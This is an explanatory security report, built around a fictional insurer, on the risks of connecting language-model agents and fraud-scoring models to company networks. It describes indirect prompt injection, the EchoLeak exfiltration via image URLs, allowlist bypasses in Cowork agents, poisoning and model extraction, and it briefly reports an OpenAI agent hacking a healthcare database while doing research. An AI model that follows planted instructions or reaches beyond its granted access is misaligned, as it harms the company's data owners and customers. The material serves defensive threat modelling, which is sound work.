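# Security risks of connecting language models and predictive AI to company networks

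## How language models and predictive systems are connected to company networks

Companies connect two broad kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) to their networks. A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. LLMs are a type of generative AI, as are models that make images or sound. Predictive AI outputs a score, a class or a forecast rather than new content, such as the probability that an insurance claim is fraudulent. Much of the security risk comes from the connections, which include the mail and documents these systems receive, the databases they can access, and the messages and decisions that result from their output.

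Insurers use both language models and predictive systems. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 companies in 25 countries already used generative AI, though most had got no further than proofs of concept. Agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, were rarer. They made up 84 of 957 uses, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the survey. The examples below use a fictional insurer with 2,000 staff, an LLM assistant that can act on claims, and a model that scores claims for fraud. Its use of AI is somewhat more advanced than that of most companies in the survey.

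### How each kind of model turns input into output

A predictive model learns from past cases whose outcome the company already knows. For fraud, each case is a row of numbers describing a claim (its amount, the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims) together with a label, fraudulent or honest. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit the labels as well as they can. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, multiplies each feature of the claim by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a probability p. With made-up weights and just two features it might look like this:

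z = −5 + 2 × (1 if the policy is under 30 days old, otherwise 0) + 1 × (number of claims in the past year)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A claim on an old policy with no earlier claims has z = −5 and a fraud probability of about 0.7%. On a two-week-old policy with two earlier claims, z rises to −1 and the probability to 27%. If the insurer sends every claim above 20% to an investigator, a person reviews the second claim. If the same claimant had waited until the policy was 30 days old, z would have been −3 and the probability about 5%, so no investigator would have reviewed the claim. Working fraud models use many more features and usually more complicated functions, but they also take in a row of numbers and return a single number.

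Software first splits the text given to an LLM, called the prompt, into tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The prompt usually contains much more than the user's question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The assistant's prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), an earlier question and answer about a company's income, a new question about its cash flow, and two documents from a database. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David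 C, December 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so a sentence planted in a document can work as a command, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

A fraudster can send input to the fraud model only through the fields of a claim, while the assistant accepts any text. The insurer trains the fraud model on its own claims but rents access to an LLM that another company trained. Vassilev and colleagues note that in generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and that one model's weaknesses can carry over into many products. The two kinds of system overlap somewhat, since an LLM can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a customer's letter is friendly or hostile.

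### Hosted models, retrieval and agents

The simplest connection is a hosted interface. The company's software sends a prompt over the internet to the provider's servers and receives text back. Whatever staff put in the prompt leaves the network, but the reply has no effect until a person or program acts on it. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) treats hosted interfaces as the first phase of development, followed by document retrieval and then agents, with each phase inheriting the security gaps of the one before.

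On its own, a hosted model has no access to the company's files. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and similar programs, works similarly. According to Microsoft, when a user types a prompt, Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents that the user has permission to open. It then adds the relevant material to the prompt, sends the expanded prompt to the LLM and returns the answer to the program.

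The permission check does not come free with the search. Search software ranks passages by how well they match the question, whoever may or may not read them. Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition as a rule. For a question q from a user u, a document d may enter the prompt only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is the cut-off for relevance and P is the company's access policy. They tested a system that several tenants (separate customers or departments) shared. Without the second half of the rule, 98–100% of their probes brought up another tenant's data.

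A connector is the software and credentials that link a model to a data store, application or tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connectors, divides the work among hosts (the LLM applications that open connections), clients (the parts of a host that handle those connections) and servers (services that supply data or tools). Its July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes the host responsible for enforcing security boundaries, so a company cannot rely on the server's developer to do so.

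An agent combines these parts in a loop. Suppose a customer writes to the insurer that a car repair cost more than the estimate. Software places the email in the prompt, along with a list of the tools on offer. The model's first output is a line of structured text that requests the claim record. Ordinary software recognises the request, queries the database with the connector's credentials and adds the result to the prompt. The model runs again and requests an amendment, which the software carries out. The third run produces a reply to the customer and no further request, and the loop stops. Arceo and Narsing write such a sequence as

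E = i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

where each i is a run of the model, each φ a call to a tool, each r a response, and ∅ the absence of a call. The model only ever emits text. The surrounding software either acts on that text or refuses, which makes it the natural place for checks. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

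### Scoring services and retraining

Predictive models often sit behind a scoring service. Claims software sends the service the fields of a new claim and gets a score back, and a rule then determines whether the claim is paid, held or referred to an investigator. The insurer's fraud model scores 10,000 claims a day, of which about 100, or 1%, are fraudulent. Because fraud is so rare, wrongly flagging just 1% of the 9,900 honest claims would raise 99 false alarms a day, roughly one for every real fraud. The service also returns scores through a portal to brokers, the independent firms that sell the insurer's policies, so people outside the company can see how the model rates a claim.

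Fraud changes over time, so a model trained on last year's claims slowly goes out of date. To keep its model current, the insurer retrains it every month, using the decisions of its adjusters, the staff who assess claims, as labels. But if an adjuster misses a fraud, it enters the training data labelled as an honest claim.

### What the insurer's assistant can reach

The assistant has far more connections than the fraud model. People outside the organisation can write to four of its inputs: incoming mail, supplier documents, claim attachments and web pages. It also reads three sensitive stores: staff mailboxes, the document store and the claims database.

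It also has three outbound channels, or ways to send information outside the organisation: it can send mail, load web addresses and write to a supplier portal. Loading an address counts because the address itself can carry data to whoever runs the site. The assistant can also amend claims.

### Security terms

The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* divides information security into three aims. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, which the insurer's assistant would breach by mailing a medical report to a stranger. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it is lost if the assistant raises a payout from €2,000 to €20,000 because of a forged invoice. Availability means timely and reliable access, which customers lose if the assistant gets stuck repeating tool calls while they wait. Natanzi and Tang think LLM systems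 need further aims, among them "agency control", which requires a model to stay within the user's intent, its own privileges and company policy. An assistant that closes a claim when the user wanted a summary violates agency control, even with no attacker involved.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a trust boundary as a separation between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls across the boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. An LLM assistant makes this boundary hard to enforce because a stranger's email and a confidential file can end up in the same prompt.

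A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or change the system. NIST's glossary places these points on the system's boundary. An attacker could put something into the insurer's assistant through the four sources that outsiders can write to, take something out through the three outbound channels, and make changes through the assistant's power to amend claims. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that every component of an agent, including its memory and data sources, widens the attack surface.

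A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

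Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, and no way to state which applied to which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise access to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output.

An assistant that reads a stranger's email is in much the same position as that compiler, because it has access to the claims database and the stranger does not. David C considers the LLM case worse because developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers can only lower the risk and limit the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses that access to change contracts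 and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because it records every action under the agent's trusted identity.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Stealing a connector's password falls under ordinary cyber security, even if it causes the same damage.

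Attacks can take place during training or deployment. Attackers' goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, which largely correspond to the three aims of information security. "Privacy" here covers the secrecy of the model's parameters as well as personal data. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The table classifies five common attacks by stage and goal.

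| Attack | Type of AI | Stage | Main goals | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input, or query access |
| Data poisoning: changing the data a model learns from | Both | Training | Integrity, availability | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor: planting behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Both | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Typically, control of training data and of later inputs |
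| Model extraction: copying a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it queries | Both | Deployment | Privacy | Query access |
| Indirect prompt injection: planting instructions in content an LLM will read | Generative | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy | Control of that content |

NIST uses "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data. Natanzi and Tang also call it "poisoning" when an attacker inserts documents into a RAG store, and this wider use is now common.

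For predictive AI, the taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs that reach the deployed model, or may have query access, which means they can send inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. This fits the insurer well, because a fraudster can add examples by filing claims in the hope of shifting next month's model, but the adjusters decide how those claims are labeled.

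The list for generative AI keeps training data control, model control and query access, and adds resource control. Resource control is the ability to alter documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running. People outside the company can write to four of the assistant's sources, and each of these gives them some resource control.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may still be able to query it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. A broker with a portal account starts out as a black-box attacker. A former analyst who remembers which features the fraud model uses is a gray-box attacker, and so is a thief who has the model file but not the claims it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and study white-box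 attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. Attackers can also change category. For example, a broker who extracts the fraud model through the portal can then mount the stronger attacks that need inside knowledge.

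## Finding every connection between a model and the network

The insurer knows about the claims assistant and fraud model it built, but it may not know about a note-taking tool that the sales team linked to its calendars, or a summary button that a software supplier added last month. Attackers can use those connections too. To find them all, the insurer needs an inventory. It searches for models, agents and connectors, records what each one can reach, and then draws a diagram of how data moves between them.

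### Searching for models, agents and connectors

A search can start with purchasing records and lists of approved projects, but these leave out anything staff set up themselves. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about agents. It found that in the past year 82% of organisations had discovered agents they had not known about. These were most often in internal scripts and automation (51%), LLM platforms with their custom assistants and plug-ins (47%), business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had made (40%).

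The insurer's identity system lists service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people, and the outside applications that staff have allowed to access their mail or files. Network logs show traffic to LLM providers, and expense claims show subscriptions. Scripts may contain the keys that programs use to call a hosted model. Predictive models need a separate search, since a scoring model inside a claims package may never contact an LLM provider. Asking staff also helps, as long as they do not expect to be punished for answering.

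Survey figures for unapproved AI use vary widely, largely because the surveys cover different groups and different behavior. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey in which 76% of 1,020 employees had found AI tools themselves and used them for work. According to Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked*, the research firm Gartner found that 88% of employees with company AI tools also used personal ones for work. Not all of this use breaks a rule. In the HCAMag survey, 52% of workers had employers that supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, and 21% had clear guidelines for their role.

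Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents. The figure comes from a survey Microsoft commissioned, which questioned 1,725 data security leaders in mid-2025 rather than employees in general. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 21% of 2,112 businesses, and 45% of large ones, had adopted some AI tools. The person most responsible for cyber security answered for each business, and might not know about a chatbot open in a colleague's browser.

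A personal chatbot can leak whatever an employee pastes into it, but it usually has no standing access to the network. Agents often have that access, so the Cloud Security Alliance's 82% is closer to what the insurer needs to know. But Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The figure also includes organisations that found only a single stray workflow.

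The same survey found that 68% of organisations were highly confident they could see their agents. Since 82% had found an unknown agent, at least half must have both been confident and found one (68% + 82% − 100% = 50%). The Alliance regards this as a contradiction, but some organisations may have been confident because they had searched and found something. The survey gives the insurer good reason to search, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many agents the insurer will find.

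### Recording what each system can reach

For every system it finds, the insurer records who can write to the system's inputs, what the system can read and do, and whose identity it acts under. The insurer should also name an owner who can correct the entry and decide when to switch the system off. The table shows three entries.

| System | Who can write to its inputs | What it can read | What it can do | Identity |
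|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | Anyone, through mail, supplier documents, claim attachments and web pages | Staff mailboxes, document store, claims database | Send mail, load web addresses, write to the supplier portal, amend claims | Service account shared with the nightly claims import |
| Fraud model | Claimants, through claim fields; adjusters, through labels | New claims and past decisions | Return scores to claims software and brokers | Its own service account |
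| Sales team's note-taker (unapproved) | Anyone who joins a call | Calendars and files open to the employee who installed it | Mail summaries to everyone on the call | That employee's account |

These entries should describe what the credentials allow, which may be far more than the task requires. The sales team only wanted meeting notes, but the note-taker can open every file the employee can. Even if the list of permissions is accurate, an agent may exceed them. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research.

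To fill in the third column, the insurer has to know which of its data stores are sensitive. Many companies would have to work this out first. DSIT found that only 29% of businesses had a list of their critical assets, although 70% of large businesses did.

### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

Next the insurer draws a diagram with a box for each system and store, an arrow for each movement of data, and a line at each trust boundary. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies the two boundaries that matter most when a model searches documents. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the store, and retrieved passages cross the second when the system adds them to the prompt.

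Suppose a garage emails a repair invoice on Monday and software files it in the insurer's document store. On Thursday an adjuster asks the assistant about typical repair costs, and the search returns a passage from the invoice. The prompt now contains text written by someone outside the company. The insurer would miss this if the diagram showed the document store simply as a trusted internal source. Each arrow therefore needs a label with the text's original source as well as the place it was last stored.

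Nouyep and colleagues divide a RAG system into 11 modules with eight attack surfaces. Some modules, such as the one that builds the search index, are not directly exposed, but an attacker can still reach them by planting a document upstream. Their catalogue lists 41 risks. A user enters six properties of a system, including its network exposure and the type of data it draws on, and gets back the risks that apply. The catalogue is probably more useful for finding where attacks enter than for choosing remedies, because 31 of the 43 publications behind it concern attacks and only nine concern defences.

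### Three conditions for data theft

The diagram also shows which systems an attacker could use to steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the model follows it by reading the private data and sending it out. The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing.

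Aim Labs, a security research group, found all three in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sent an email with instructions placed among passages on ordinary office topics, so that Copilot's search would retrieve the email when an employee asked a routine question. Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft had restricted which sites images could load from, but one approved site forwarded requests to any address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

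The insurer's assistant has four sources that outsiders can write to, three sensitive stores and three outbound channels. Any source can combine with any store and any channel, so the number of possible paths is

4 × 3 × 3 = 36

One path runs from a claim attachment through the staff mailboxes to the supplier portal. If the insurer stops the assistant from loading web addresses, two channels remain:

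4 × 3 × 2 = 24

This does not cut the risk by a third, because an attacker needs only one open path and can use outgoing mail instead. To close all the paths, the insurer has to bring one of the three numbers down to zero. It could block every outbound channel as soon as the assistant has read anything from outside:

4 × 3 × 0 = 0

The assistant can send information out only until it reads outside content, because until then no outsider has had a chance to instruct it. The block must also apply when the assistant retrieves that content later, such as when it opens Monday's invoice on Thursday. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer a customer's email unless a person sends the reply. Even so, Willison's running collection, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. The assistant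 would be of little use to the insurer if it could not read claims or customers' letters.

Some recent models are much better at ignoring planted instructions. In July 2026, a firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models in Claude Code, a coding agent, and none succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation and doubts that the agent could stop an attack that arrives in a malicious software package. The path count is still useful because it shows what an attacker could reach if one planted instruction got through.

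### What the count leaves out

The count covers data leaving the company, but an attacker may only want to change something inside it. A forged invoice could cause the assistant to raise a payout without sending any data out. The insurer has four sources that outsiders can write to and one way for the assistant to amend claims, which adds 4 × 1 = 4 paths. Blocking outgoing messages closes none of them. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026, similarly restricts outbound requests, but OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

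The answer also depends on finding every outbound channel. In a May 2026 case described by Willison, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send mail to its user's own inbox without approval. Mail that seemed internal could then send data out, because opening the message could load images from outside sites, and the image requests could carry links to private files. In January, researchers bypassed a list of approved sites in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The list included Anthropic's own service, so they had the agent upload files there with an attacker's key. If the insurer overlooked one such channel, its rule would leave 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 paths open instead of none.

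Paths can also run through more than one system. If the note-taker saves its summaries in the document store, the claims assistant can end up reading what a stranger said on a sales call. Counting each system separately would miss this path. The count also includes only outside attackers, although a dishonest employee can write to internal documents that the assistant reads.

The count does not apply to the fraud model, because a broker can learn about the model from the scores that the portal is supposed to return, without planting any instructions.

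### How new connections enlarge the attack surface

Because the numbers multiply, each new connector adds several paths. A fifth source that outsiders can write to would raise the insurer's count from 36 to 45, while a fourth store or channel would instead raise it to 48. Some connectors are a source, a store and a channel at once. If the insurer connected the assistant to a chat service shared with repair garages, outsiders could write to the service, the service would hold private conversations, and messages sent through it would leave the company. The count would then rise from 36 to 5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

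Connectors with several of these powers are common. Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) examined 500 published servers for the Model Context Protocol and found that 62% could both read local data and reach the internet. Half could run commands on the host machine. Reco sells security software for agents, and the published servers may differ from the ones companies install. Still, the result is a good reason to check a connector's combined powers before approving it.

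Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies sorts the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The purchasing agent described earlier, whose access an attacker used to approve payments, involves all five. The company had given the agent that access to speed up approvals and had checked its permissions only when it went live. Other agents had come to rely on its output.

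The agencies use this story mainly to illustrate privilege risk, since the attacker inherited far more access than the compromised tool needed. Checking permissions only once is a fault of design and configuration. Behaviour risk covers agents that act in unintended ways, by mistake or because someone manipulates them. Here, the agent carried out the attacker's carefully worded requests. The other agents trusted its output, which is a structural risk because it lets one failure spread. The logs record the attacker's payments under the agent's trusted name, which weakens accountability.

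The inventory's access and identity columns show excessive privilege and unclear accountability, and the arrows between agents show structural risk, but behavioural risk is harder to see in a table. In another of the agencies' examples, an update agent has permission to write across a company's file systems. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The inventory would show that the agent could delete the logs, but only testing could show how readily it would do so.

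The agencies also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer's assistant reads medical reports and amends claims, so its use falls well outside that advice. Its inventory entry should record who accepted the risk and why.

### How inventories go out of date

A project's access often remains after the project ends. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of unknown agents, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Suppose the insurer tried out a tool that sorted staff mail and abandoned it after three months. Unless someone revokes the tool's credentials, whoever obtains them can still read the mailboxes. Deleting the tool's inventory entry when the trial ends may make this worse, because the access is then no longer recorded anywhere.

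Shared accounts can make an AI agent's activity hard to tell from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run under human identities, while 74% said that agents often received more access than they needed. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write it.

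The insurer's assistant shares an account with the nightly claims import. The import has to write to thousands of claim records, so the assistant can too. If a payout changes overnight, the log shows the same account name whichever program made the change. When two rows of the inventory list the same account, the insurer should treat each system as having the permissions in both rows until it gives each system its own account.

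Suppliers can also change a system after the insurer has recorded it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that an agent may arrive as a plug-in or a new feature in existing software, without a formal purchase. For example, a supplier could update the insurer's document store with a summary tool that reads every file, including those from outsiders.

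Changes to a product's defaults can also make an inventory wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, so that software rather than the user reviews most of the agent's actions. An inventory that still listed a person as approving each action would be wrong, even though the new default may well be safer. In a test that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%.

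For these reasons, the insurer needs to repeat the search regularly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing the register of agents with those running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on the register. If an agent is running but not registered, the insurer should assign it an owner and review it, or shut it down. If an agent is registered but no longer running, the insurer should revoke its credentials before deleting the entry.

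## Deciding which threats matter most

An inventory shows what an attacker could reach, but not which attack the insurer should prepare for first. The insurer has one security budget to cover attacks such as a garage hiding an instruction in an invoice or a thief stealing the password that a connector uses. To divide that budget sensibly, the insurer needs a rough idea of how often each kind of attack happens and what it costs.

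### What the incident reports count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the largest collection of cases. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied data on more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials in 13%. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% in a year.

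Finance and insurance companies accounted for 1,300 of the breaches. The causes were more evenly split in this group, with 22% of breaches beginning with a vulnerability, 20% with phishing and 15% with credentials. Third parties were involved in 34%. All these figures cover every kind of computer system, and most of the breaches probably did not involve a language model or a fraud score.

For IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were weaknesses outside the model itself: compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and badly configured cloud services.

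The headline figure on "AI-enabled" breaches concerns attackers who use AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. Their targets may have no AI, so the figure is weak evidence of the danger of connecting a model. It suggests, though, that familiar attacks are getting easier to carry out. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post (jcmunera, 2026), describes Verizon's joint analysis with Anthropic of 793 attackers who had misused Claude. At least 55 known malicious programs could already perform the median technique they sought help with. The data end in February 2026, and attackers now have stronger models.

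Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of the organisations in IBM's sample had an AI incident, up from 13% a year earlier. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the figure does not mean that a typical company has a 21% chance of an AI incident. The researchers also chose the organisations by judgement, relied on what staff told them and extrapolated the costs.

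The average costs by type of attack rest on few cases. About 126 organisations (21% of 602) had an AI incident. If the 27% is a share of those, each of the two most common types had about 34 cases, and every other type had fewer. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports the highest average losses for model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs, at $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. Badly configured cloud services cost an average of $5.25 million, evasion $4.72 million, and compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins $4.37 million. With so few cases, the $180,000 gap between model inversion and prompt injection means very little.

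IBM also found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This does not by itself show that poor access controls caused the breaches. Only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on their AI models and data, so many of those without controls reported no AI incident.

### Case studies in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2025 the catalogue held 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a later count of 84 techniques and 42 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with banks, technology companies and others contributed more than 20 of the new cases, and that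 MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

MITRE labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" ones have appeared in a real attack. An insurer can use the labels to set aside techniques that have worked only in research.

ATLAS is a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because people choose which cases to submit. A rise from 33 cases to 42 may reflect more attacks or more contributors. The cases are more useful for learning how attacks unfold. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE used the mapping to identify the "chokepoint" techniques attackers relied on, which are good places to put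 a defence.

### Why poisoning and quiet data theft are under-counted

These sources can include only attacks that somebody noticed. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Someone who poisoned the insurer's fraud model would obtain no data, so Verizon would not count the attack as a breach, however much it cost the insurer.

Poisoning would also be hard to notice. Suppose the fraud model normally misses 20% of the roughly 3,000 fraudulent claims it sees in a month, or 600. Chance alone would make that number vary, with a standard deviation of

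√(3,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 22

If poisoning let 30 more frauds through, the insurer could not see the increase, because it records each missed fraud as an honest claim. Even if it could count missed frauds, 30 more would look like a slightly bad month.

Data theft can also look like ordinary activity. A broker who copies the fraud model through the portal sends the same kinds of query as any other broker, and the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot hid stolen data in a request for an image. IBM's study covers breaches that the victims discovered, and even those took an average of 247 days to identify and contain. Of the organisations that had suffered a malicious attack, 11% could not tell whether AI was involved.

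Hidden attacks may still be rare. If companies notice one poisoning in ten, three reported cases would mean 30 real ones, but nobody has measured what fraction they notice. The insurer should therefore widen its range of estimates for such attacks rather than move them to the top of the list.

### Comparing the threats

The table compares seven threats. The second column draws on Natanzi and Tang, who group attackers by what they can access. The incident reports record victims' losses rather than attackers' spending, so the third column is a judgement.

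| Threat | Who can do it | Cost to the attacker | What it can damage | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and excess permissions | Outsiders who phish, buy or steal a key; dishonest staff | Low | Everything the account can read or change | Real attacks, in large numbers |
| Compromised suppliers | Outsiders who break into a supplier; the supplier's own staff | Medium to high, but one break-in can reach many customers | Data the supplier holds and systems it connects to | Real attacks, in large numbers |
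| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can write to a source the model reads | Low per attempt, though some models now resist most attempts | Whatever the assistant can read, send or amend | Demonstrations on live products; incidents reported to IBM |
| Data poisoning | Claimants, staff, or anyone whose text ends up in training data | Low for filing claims; higher for influencing a supplier's model | Decisions, for as long as the model is in use | Mainly laboratories; some incidents reported to IBM |
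| Evasion | Anyone who controls an input, such as a claimant | Low if the attacker can see scores; otherwise trial and error | Individual decisions, such as payouts | Incidents reported to IBM; laboratories |
| Model extraction and data leakage | Anyone who can query the model | Many queries for extraction; sometimes only one for leakage | Secrecy of the model and of personal data | Real incidents for leakage; mainly laboratories for extraction |
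| Exhaustion of computing budget | Anyone who can give the system work, or who has a stolen key | Very low | Availability and running costs | Real attacks with stolen keys; otherwise mainly laboratories |

One attack can involve several rows. In a 2025 campaign that jcmunera describes, attackers obtained access tokens from Drift, an application made by the software company Salesloft. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' accounts on Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and the attackers used the tokens to steal those records. Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler were among the victims. The attackers exploited both a supplier and a connector's permissions, and did not need to trick a model.

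An attacker can also start from a weak position and improve it. In an example from Natanzi and Tang, an ordinary user plants text on a public web page and waits for an agent to retrieve it. The attacker then uses the agent's actions to gain more access. The insurer would underestimate this attacker if it scored each step separately.

### Modelling an attack step by step

The insurer needs threat modelling to see how an attack would unfold in its own systems, because industry figures cannot show this. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they want and what steps they would take to get it. The insurer can begin with its data-flow diagram and go through a checklist such as STRIDE for every box and arrow. The letters stand for spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

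A checklist identifies many threats but doesn't rank them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) proposes a method for scoring whole attack paths, developed for a healthcare assistant. The insurer could apply this method to its own assistant as follows.

The analysis starts with an attacker's goal, such as stealing medical reports, and maps the routes to it as a tree. Each route has preconditions, which the attacker must meet first, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. For example, the precondition might be getting planted text into the document store by emailing a claim. In the execution step, an adjuster asks a question, the search retrieves the text, and the assistant follows the instructions in it and sends out the reports.

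The insurer then rates how easy each step is. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard for rating software flaws. Its exploitability formula is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Attack vector (AV) is 0.85 if the attacker can work over the internet and lower if they must be closer. Attack complexity (AC) is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. Privileges required (PR) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. User interaction (UI) is 0.85 if the attack requires no action by a legitimate user and 0.62 if it does. The analyst chooses these ratings by finding a published software flaw that resembles the step and copying its values.

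Anyone can email a claim, so that step gets the highest possible rating. The execution step is lower because it depends on an adjuster's question:

E(email a claim) = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

E(planted instruction) = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8

If an attacker can choose between steps, the method uses the highest score, since the attacker will choose the easiest step. If the attacker must complete several steps, the method uses the lowest. This path requires both steps, so its score is the lower of the two, 2.8.

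The insurer adds the damage only once, at the goal. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A serious loss of confidentiality alone has C = 0.56 and zeros for the others:

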